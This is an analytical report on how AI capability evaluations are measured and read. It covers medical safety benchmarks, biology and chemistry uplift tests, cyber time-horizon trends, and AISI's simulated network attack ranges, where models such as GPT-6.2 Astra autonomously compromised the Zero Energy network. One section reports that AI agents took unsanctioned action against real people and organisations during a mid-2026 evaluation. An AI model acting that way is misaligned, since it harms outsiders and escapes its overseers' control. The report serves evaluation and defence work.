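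Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counts as one response, about 28 failed. By the method used earlier for error-free cases, the true failure rate would be below about 0.55% at 95% confidence, if later conversations resemble those in the trial. Members of the public ask different questions and are less able to notice a wrong answer. Trials with people are needed to measure what happens when they act on the answers.

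### Two tests from outside the large developers

Proniakin and colleagues built a test called MedMistake from errors that models had already made. They had one language model play a patient and another play a doctor, then had language-model judges look for mistakes in the conversations. In one conversation, the patient was taking ibuprofen, and the AI doctor said there were no major interactions with the antidepressants it proposed, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut.

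The pipeline wrote one question for each of 7,010 mistakes, designed to provoke the same error, and put it to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both answered correctly, it could write a harder version and try again. At least one of the two models repeated the mistake in 3,390 cases. The rate was 74% for patient safety and triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) and 3% for lifestyle advice. Medical experts then reviewed 299 of the questions and confirmed 211 distinct ones as valid. More than a quarter of the sample was not confirmed, which is a good reason to put little weight on the unchecked questions.

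In December 2025, Proniakin and colleagues reported how 12 models did on the confirmed questions. The models included GPT-4o (15% correct), Claude Opus 4.5 (28%), Gemini 3 Pro (32%), GPT-5 (44%), GPT-5.1 (39%) and GPT-5.2 (53%). On the nine questions about urgency and triage, no model got more than three right.

These figures are a poor guide to how often the models err in ordinary use, because the set contains only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. The selection also puts those two models at a disadvantage. A model's answers vary between attempts, and a question it failed partly by bad luck will count against it more than against a model that wasn't used in the selection. Some of GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from how Proniakin and colleagues chose the questions. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is fairer, since neither model was used to choose them.

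In the second test, described in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) put 300 questions about children's health to three open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Half the questions came from real patients, and a language model wrote the other half to imitate worried parents who press for a definite answer. A program scored each reply out of 15 by searching for set phrases, giving points, for example, for recommending a doctor and not stating a diagnosis.

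Zolfaghari reports that average safety scores rose from 5.50 in an earlier round to about 10 in this one. What the score measures probably changed between rounds, so the rise is weak evidence for the progress between model generations that Zolfaghari infers from it. The earlier round tested Llama 3.1 models, and Llama 3.1 8B, from that same generation, scored 10.36 in the new round. The scoring rules had changed in between, with a lower limit on points for cautious wording. The score's main components hardly moved. Models recommended a doctor in 96% of replies before and 91 to 100% afterwards, and gave inappropriate diagnoses in 12.3% before and 6 to 13% afterwards.

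The study's other main finding, that the smaller models were safer than the largest one, mostly reflects failed requests rather than differences in safety. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the lowest average, 9.70, but 24 of its 300 requests failed because the hosting service was overloaded, and Zolfaghari scored each failure as zero. Dividing the same total by the 276 replies that arrived gives 10.54, higher than either smaller model's average.

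Zolfaghari found that replies to questions about seizures gave an inappropriate diagnosis 33% of the time, against 9% overall, and only 67% of them recommended a doctor, against 96% overall. An overall average would hide this kind of weakness, but there were only nine seizure questions, and a phrase such as "sounds like a febrile seizure" counted as a diagnosis even if it was correct. Zolfaghari also found that none of the 900 replies recognised an emergency. This is hard to believe, because the models had instructions to send emergencies to hospital and the program that checked the replies only had to find words such as "urgent" or "911", so the program may have been faulty.

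### How an average can rise while serious errors persist

Suppose a test has 1,000 conversations, ten of which describe emergencies. A reply to an emergency scores 100 if it sends the patient to hospital and 0 if it does not. The old version of a system averages 60 on the ordinary conversations and misses two emergencies, so its overall score is (990 × 60 + 8 × 100)/1,000, or 60.2. The new version averages 70 on the ordinary conversations and also misses two emergencies. Its overall score is almost ten points higher, at 70.1, although it sends no more emergency patients to hospital than the old version did. If it missed all ten emergencies, it would still score 69.3.

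OpenAI's own figures show something similar. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 10.5 points higher than GPT-4o on HealthBench overall, but 6.1 points lower on the Consensus criteria. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would have chosen gpt-oss-20b, which more often failed criteria that several physicians had endorsed. The four Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 stayed at about 95 on the same criteria.

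In MedMistake, GPT-5.2 answered 53% of questions correctly, up from 44% for GPT-5. That is 19 more correct answers, 11 of them on heart-related safety. Results on suicide and self-harm did not change (12 out of 25 for both models), and results on drug interactions fell from 14 out of 24 to 9. With so few questions, that fall could be chance, but the overall score does not show it.

Evaluators can deal with this by counting serious errors separately, but, as with sensitivity, only the serious cases then count as evidence. A model that answered all nine of MedMistake's triage questions correctly could still fail as many as 28% of such questions, at 95% confidence. Even HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations, would support a claim of fewer than 1% serious misses only if most of those conversations were emergencies.

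### Biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, developers and governments want to know whether a model could help someone do harm, so a rising score indicates greater risk as well as greater ability. AISI keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for each field. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions.

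In biology, human experts averaged 38%. The best models scored roughly 23% in 2022, about 40% below the experts in relative terms. They passed the experts at the beginning of 2024 and reached roughly 61% by 2025, about 60% above them. Chemistry followed somewhat later. A model that scores 61% still gets many questions wrong, and beating experts on a written test does not mean it could do their work in a laboratory.

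AISI therefore also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Two grading models mark each protocol on a ten-point scale, and AISI had selected protocols tried out in a laboratory to check that the marks were valid. The first models to produce feasible protocols appeared in late 2024. A mark below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component, and good marks elsewhere cannot make up for the omission. This rule avoids the fault in the chest-pain example, and HealthBench could use the same approach for replies that fail to tell a patient to go to hospital.

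On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, models overtook the human experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models did not overtake the experts at giving advice based on photographs until mid-2025. In a design task with several stages, models could find the parts they needed but often failed to put them together in the right order.

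Whether a model outperforms experts also depends on which experts evaluators choose. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, it used a different human standard for each set of questions. The model scored above the median specialist (22.1%) on virology questions. It scored below the consensus score of 19 scientists (54%) on questions about published laboratory procedures, and below the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts (36.4%) on questions about unpublished ones. OpenAI still applied the safeguards it reserves for models with high biological and chemical capability.

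Refusals also complicate the trend, because a model with safeguards may decline a question it could have answered and so look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore reports some scores with every refusal counted as a success, to get an upper limit on what the model knows. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 Instant scored just above the experts' 80% when refusals were counted this way, and below it otherwise. A later commentary, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, points out that GPT-6 Astra's biology scores moved little overall, and that the few large rises probably came from this adjustment. Under this scoring, a model that refuses more often will appear to know more biology, so evaluators need to publish the refusal rate beside each score.

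## Cyber tasks measured by the time they take human experts

Evaluators can measure attack skills by how long the same tasks take a human expert. Time has a fixed meaning outside the test, unlike an extra 20 points on a set of biology questions. AISI first used a coarser measure and sorted its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. In early 2024, models completed "apprentice" tasks, which suit someone with less than a year in the field, just over 10% of the time. By late 2025, they completed them half the time. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete an "expert" task, which typically calls for more than ten years' experience.

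Such levels rank tasks, but they don't show how far apart the levels are or when models will reach the next one. A time horizon expresses that distance in hours of human work, a quantity evaluators can extrapolate.

### How the method works

METR introduced the time horizon for software tasks in early 2025, and AISI later applied it to hacking. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model working alone succeeds half the time.

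Evaluators first assign each task a human completion time, either by timing experts or by asking them for an estimate. They then run the model on every task several times, since the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. AISI usually makes ten attempts per task, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for METR. Next, they fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

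P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. The logarithm suits tasks that range from one second to 16 hours, as METR's did, because every doubling in length is an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the observed successes and failures.

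Suppose the fit gives h = 1 hour and b = 1. The model then has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person 15 minutes, 50% at a one-hour task and 20% at a four-hour task.

To get a trend, evaluators repeat this for successive models and plot the horizons of the best ones against their release dates. They fit an exponential curve, which becomes a straight line if the horizon is on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

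### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

In the example, where b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In general, setting P(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). This is a tenth of the 50% horizon when b is 0.6 and half of it when b is 2, because success falls more steeply with task length as b increases. With b at 1, requiring 99% success would shorten the one-hour horizon to 36 seconds.

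Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives reliability as one reason why a model with a one-hour horizon may still not have taken over much shorter tasks at work. How reliable a model an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. If a model has a 50% success rate on a task, four independent attempts will produce at least one success 94% of the time, so the model is very useful to an attacker who can retry freely. The attacker needs a much more reliable model if the first mistake alerts the defenders.

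The 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate only if b stays the same from model to model. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both levels, so b had probably not changed much. In office work, horizons at different success rates seem to grow at different rates. The newsletter *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes a study in which MIT researchers had workers judge AI output on about 3,000 text-based job tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the 50% horizon of frontier models rose from three or four hours to a week, and the 70% horizon rose from one minute to one hour.

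If a week means 40 working hours, the 50% horizon doubled about every 4.3 months and the 70% horizon about every 2.5 months. In that study, success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a model with a 50% horizon of a week would have an 80% horizon of about six minutes. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which success rate it refers to.

### AISI's narrow cyber suite

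AISI calculates its time horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for example by reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) or by attacking a web application. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the suite has 95 tasks in the style of capture-the-flag contests, where players break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text.

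AISI found in its December 2025 trends report that the 50% horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It called the eight-month doubling time an "estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could well have been shorter. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months applies to the 80% horizon since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The two figures cover different periods, so the later one doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong.

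AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", because AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview (a difference within the margin of error) and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also solved nearly all the longest tasks in the suite in every attempt. If AISI used the same set of tasks for both results, most of the expert-level tasks it failed must have been shorter ones. The tasks that a model still fails may be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long they take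 human experts.

### The Lyptus study and its forerunner

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) made an early estimate of the 50% horizon for hacking by combining five public sets of tasks. The tasks ranged from terminal commands that take a person a few seconds to contest problems that take about a day. Peters found that the horizon doubled roughly every five months and had reached six minutes by June 2025.

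Six minutes was probably too low. Peters ran each model only once per task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate the human times. His main anchor was *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 problems from four hacking contests. It lists the time the first team took to solve each problem, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. One of the contests had more than 4,000 teams, and the fastest of thousands finishes well before a typical expert would. This makes the tasks, and therefore the horizon, look shorter than they are. In a reply to a reader, Peters agreed that this could be a large part of why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

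Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, then planned a larger version with more models, several runs per task and time estimates from a professional. Peters also wanted tasks built on real vulnerabilities in real software, because all his longer tasks had come from contests.

A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, made most of these changes in 2026. It covered seven task sets, including two of the kind Peters had wanted to add. Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the human times for 291 tasks. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

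If the horizon doubled every 5.7 months to reach 3.1 hours, the best models of June 2025, eight months earlier, would have had a horizon of about 70 minutes. Peters measured six minutes. Both figures describe the same models, so most of the difference must come from the tasks, the human times and how the researchers ran the models. The two doubling times, five months and 5.7 months, are much closer. Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor don't change the doubling time.

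The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon of 3.1 hours was measured with a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase of that size would take ten months.

Lyptus also found that GLM-5, an open-weight model, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, near the middle of AISI's later range of four to seven months. Since the doubling time is also 5.7 months, GLM-5's horizon was about half that of the best closed models on the trend line.

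### A series without human times

Irregular groups its private tasks by difficulty and reports the success rate in each group. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows steady gains on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On hard tasks, which require chaining several vulnerabilities or analysing an unfamiliar protocol, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, although models may have seen some of its public problems in training.

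The success rate on hard tasks rose faster than the time-horizon trends would suggest. On a logistic curve with b at 1, a rise from 5% to 60% on tasks of one length requires a horizon about 28 times as long. That is 4.8 doublings, which would take almost two years at 4.7 months each. Either success on these tasks depends much more steeply on length, or something else changed. Irregular changed its scaffolds between measurements, and it credits the jump to better scaffolds and training data as well as better reasoning. The series therefore supports the claim that models became able to do hard tasks in late 2025, but it doesn't isolate the models' own rate of progress.

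### Software and other fields

METR's software series is the longest-running comparison. In its January 2026 update, the 50% horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. The upper end is more than four times the lower, which equals about nine months of growth at METR's doubling time since 2023.

| Series | Tasks | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time |
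|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
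| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |

In every series, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. This suggests that progress sped up around 2024, but it also means that the estimate depends partly on which starting date the analyst chooses. AISI has a reason for starting in late 2024, because reasoning models were a new kind of system.

*Think Fast* (2026) offers some support for that reason. It estimated time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days (about 8 to 13 months), depending on the field. That is much slower than the recent trends in the table, as one would expect if written reasoning had driven much of the speed-up. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and several fields had only a few sets of questions.

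AISI compared its trend with METR's using the same 80% success rate and start date, late 2024. METR's data gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included, and AISI's gave 4.7. This agreement is reassuring, but the two series are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks.

METR has also found similar exponential trends in fields such as mathematics, competitive programming and the use of ordinary computer programs, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI analyzed OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes. The best systems at the time scored a little over 40%, although models of the same generation could often complete programming tasks that take people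 an hour or more. A hospital or a bank therefore can't apply a horizon for hacking or programming to its own work.

METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor who doesn't know the organisation could do in eight hours. Even in software, it doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a professional does in that time. The comparison is fairly natural for attacks, since an outsider who breaks into a company usually doesn't know its network either.

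### An extrapolation that missed

Suppose that in late 2025 a defender wanted to know when models would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 4.9 times (log2(30)). That would take 39 months, until December 2028, if the horizon doubles every eight months, or 23 months, until August 2027, if it doubles every 4.7 months.

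By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had solved five of AISI's six tasks that take human experts more than eight hours on every attempt. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview did not need the limit removed. If these results can be taken at face value, models could do eight-hour tasks about 15 months earlier than the faster forecast predicted and two and a half years earlier than the slower one.

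Luck is unlikely to explain the miss. On the 4.7-month trend, the 80% horizon in May 2026 would have been about 52 minutes. With b at 1, a model with that horizon has roughly a 30% chance of solving an eight-hour task and about a 1% chance of solving at least five of six such tasks. A poor starting estimate doesn't explain the miss either. For the 4.7-month trend to reach eight hours by May 2026, Sonnet 4.5's horizon would have had to be about two and a half hours, nine times AISI's figure.

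Within months, AI capabilities had outpaced the trend line, leaving defenders less time to prepare than it implied. AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, but defenders need a date to plan for and may be tempted to treat the faster of two published estimates as the worst case. Even that estimate was far too slow here, and a defender who waited for a yearly test would have found out even later.

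Six tasks are too few to establish the new horizon, though. If a model solves all six, the method used earlier for error-free cases shows with 95% confidence only that it can solve at least 61% of tasks like these. If it solves five, the lower bound is 42%. To support a claim of 80% from long tasks alone, a model would have to solve 14 different ones without a failure. Repeated attempts don't add much, because they test the same six tasks.

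The six tasks also can't show the models' current limit, because the longest takes human experts only 12 hours. To tell whether the models made a single jump or the trend has become faster, AISI would need tasks long enough to distinguish these two models from their successors.

### Objections to the estimates

Many of the human times are estimates. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. AISI argues that human times, though flawed, are a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

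If experts overestimate the time for every task by half, every horizon is too long but the doubling time is unaffected. If they overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the measured doubling time is too short. Suppose the tasks labelled eight hours really take four, while the 16-minute labels are right. The increase from the short tasks to the long ones is then 3.9 doublings instead of 4.9, and a measured doubling time of 4.7 months over that range should have been 5.9. An error of this size would make progress look a quarter faster than it was, which is not nearly enough to explain the miss in the forecast.

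A second objection is that the suite had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks with human times between one and four hours, the range where all the progress of 2025 took place. A single task therefore changes the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks stayed the same. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

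AISI concedes the point for its own suite and says that a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower the estimates. It calculates its error bars by recalculating the horizon 1,000 times with randomly resampled tasks and runs. The error bars show how much the estimates depend on the selection of existing tasks, but not how they would change if the suite included a kind of task it lacks.

The token cap can also be criticized for making the horizons artificial, but AISI accepts this to keep results comparable. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at its sixth long task only because it ran out of tokens. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The cap also flattens the trend, so it can't have made progress look faster than it was.

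The fit also uses few models, so one unusual model could skew it. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time estimated from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. With 4.1 months, the forecast for eight hours moves from 23 months to 20, so no single model explains why the forecast missed. The check doesn't test the choice of starting date, which changes the estimates in the table far more.

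The most important practical objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Each has a known solution and a clear goal, while a real intruder has to discover what is worth attacking. In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at individual steps but poor at keeping a plan coherent over thousands of actions, remembering the state of a network, and changing course after a dead end. AISI does not claim that its time horizons show how well models would perform against defended systems, and it built its simulated networks partly to test longer attacks.

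### Since May 2026

The tasks have become too easy for the models faster than evaluators can replace them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its newly enlarged software suite as nearly saturated. AISI's suite reached the same point in spring, and AISI has since relied more on its simulated networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December 2026, after two OpenAI models had solved the newest network, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down.

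That statement is hard to turn into a number. AISI left its simulated networks out of its May time-horizon estimates because it had only two of them, and success on one more isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. The 4.7-month figure still describes only the models that came before Mythos Preview. A defender who uses it today assumes that progress has slowed back to that rate, which the last two models on AISI's chart both exceeded.

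## Simulated attacks on company networks

A model that does well on separate hacking skills may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's short network-attack exercises, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built. Simulated networks like this one, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can pursue a goal through many steps that depend on one another.

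AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have arranged machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of attack that starts after an intruder has gained access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections, and its attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control.

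A human expert would need 20 hours in total, which is less than 40 minutes per step on average. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in connecting the steps. The model has to keep track of what it has found, choose between leads and recognise dead ends. If it gets stuck at step 12, it never reaches the remaining 20 steps, even if they are easy.

### How AISI scores a run

AISI records how many steps the model completed in each run and how many runs reached the end. The step count is useful because an intruder who gets only halfway may already have done damage.

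Steps vary in difficulty. Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, has only seven steps according to Help Net Security, but it went unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, which has 32. Within a single range, one hard step can hold up a model that was making good progress. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

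AISI points out that the number of steps completed doesn't show why a model stalled at a particular step. The model may lack the skill for that step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. The difference matters if a human attacker is working with the model, because a person could fairly easily supply one missing skill.

The result also depends on the token budget, which was 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, so text it rereads counts again. Once the working text passes 130,000 tokens, their software replaces the earlier part with the model's summary of it. A poor summary could lead the model to repeat earlier work. The model receives feedback on whether it has completed the attack, but not on partial progress.

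Even a budget of 100 million tokens may be too small to show how far a model can get. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still completing more steps of the attack when it reached that limit. A full run at 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker could easily afford a larger budget.

The curves of steps against tokens are less reliable at large budgets. For some older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five after that, so a change in the curve past 10 million tokens may come from the smaller sample.

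### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack, did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

Most of this gain came from the three finished runs. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, not far above the average for Opus 4.6. This doesn't mean that those seven runs were no better than Opus 4.6's, because leaving out a model's best runs always lowers its average. Someone who saw only the average would have seen a moderate improvement and missed that a model had taken over the whole network for the first time.

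OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 completions in 10 attempts, while AISI reported 3 in 10 in May, a difference that means little with so few attempts.

The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The earlier checkpoint never got past the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

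Open-weight models trailed closed models by more on the ranges than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few ranges. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, so an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. The extra runs would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it always stalled at the same step.

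The ranges were also easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and planned to build harder ones.

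### An incident during testing

During a routine cyber evaluation in mid-2026, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The models involved included Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 1 October, AISI described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

Such incidents can leave gaps in the record, because evaluators can't safely run their most dangerous tests until they secure the test environment. New security measures can also make later results harder to compare with earlier ones, for example if a model loses access to information or tools that its predecessors had. AISI ran all its tests on Zero Energy without an internet connection.

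### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. The protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

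The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. To succeed, a model had to obtain a stored credential belonging to the research systems' administrator. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

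| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | No planted route |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on machines |
| People responding to alarms | None | None |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Closer to the inner systems than AISI intended, with no login details |
| First reported solution | April 2026 | December 2026 |

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

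GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78%. This result doesn't show how many other networks the model could break into, because every attempt was on the same one.

Two models now succeed every time, so the range can show further progress only in speed and cost. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two and a half months later. The five hours reported in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Speed and cost are less direct measures of capability than success rate, because cost depends on OpenAI's prices and speed depends partly on how fast its computers run.

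AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress outpaced AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during the year. The experts' forecasts and the extrapolation from doubling times both underestimated progress.

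### Conditions that helped the models

A router configuration error makes the failed prediction less clear-cut. It let the models skip part of the attack AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The error can't easily explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network better and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. This should show how much the advantage mattered.

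AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked badly on simulated machines. This may have made the task easier, since the goal was to obtain a credential. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A careful company would have installed those, but plenty of companies run software a few months out of date.

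The network was small and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services, which could add protections that the models did not have to overcome. But Zero Energy lacked real users and the neglected old systems that accumulate in large organisations, which give intruders more opportunities. It is therefore unclear whether the simulated network was easier or harder to attack than a real one.

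OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off during the tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what a customer could get the public versions to do.

The most important thing missing from these simulations is a security team. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each carries a 5% chance that someone notices and shuts the intruder out. An attacker that performs every step perfectly would finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Researchers can't learn from an undefended range which figure is more realistic, or whether a model would behave more cautiously if being noticed had consequences.

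Irregular separately tested evasion (avoiding detection), where GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding on Zero Energy, but apparently became little better at staying hidden. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This does not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations tested different systems and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

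Speed could partly make up for poor concealment. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that these attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. A security team that doesn't see a Friday night alarm until Monday morning would be too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

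Despite these conditions, AISI wrote that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage that The Jakarta Post quoted. One reason is that it did not try everything that might improve the models' performance. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could help. On Zero Energy, these changes could make GPT-6.2 Astra faster or cheaper but could hardly raise its success rate, so this argument applies mainly to harder networks.

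The other reason is how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different places, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar system may be able to do the same on networks without planted weaknesses, where one that only recognised familiar weaknesses would do poorly. AISI inferred that the models' capabilities probably go beyond what it had measured. This is plausible but remains a judgement until AISI tests them on other networks.

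Neither reason makes up for the lack of defenders. A better scaffold might help a model attack a harder network, but its success rate could still fall sharply if defenders were watching. The result is best read as a minimum for networks that resemble Zero Energy and have nobody responding to alarms.

That may describe a fair number of real organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

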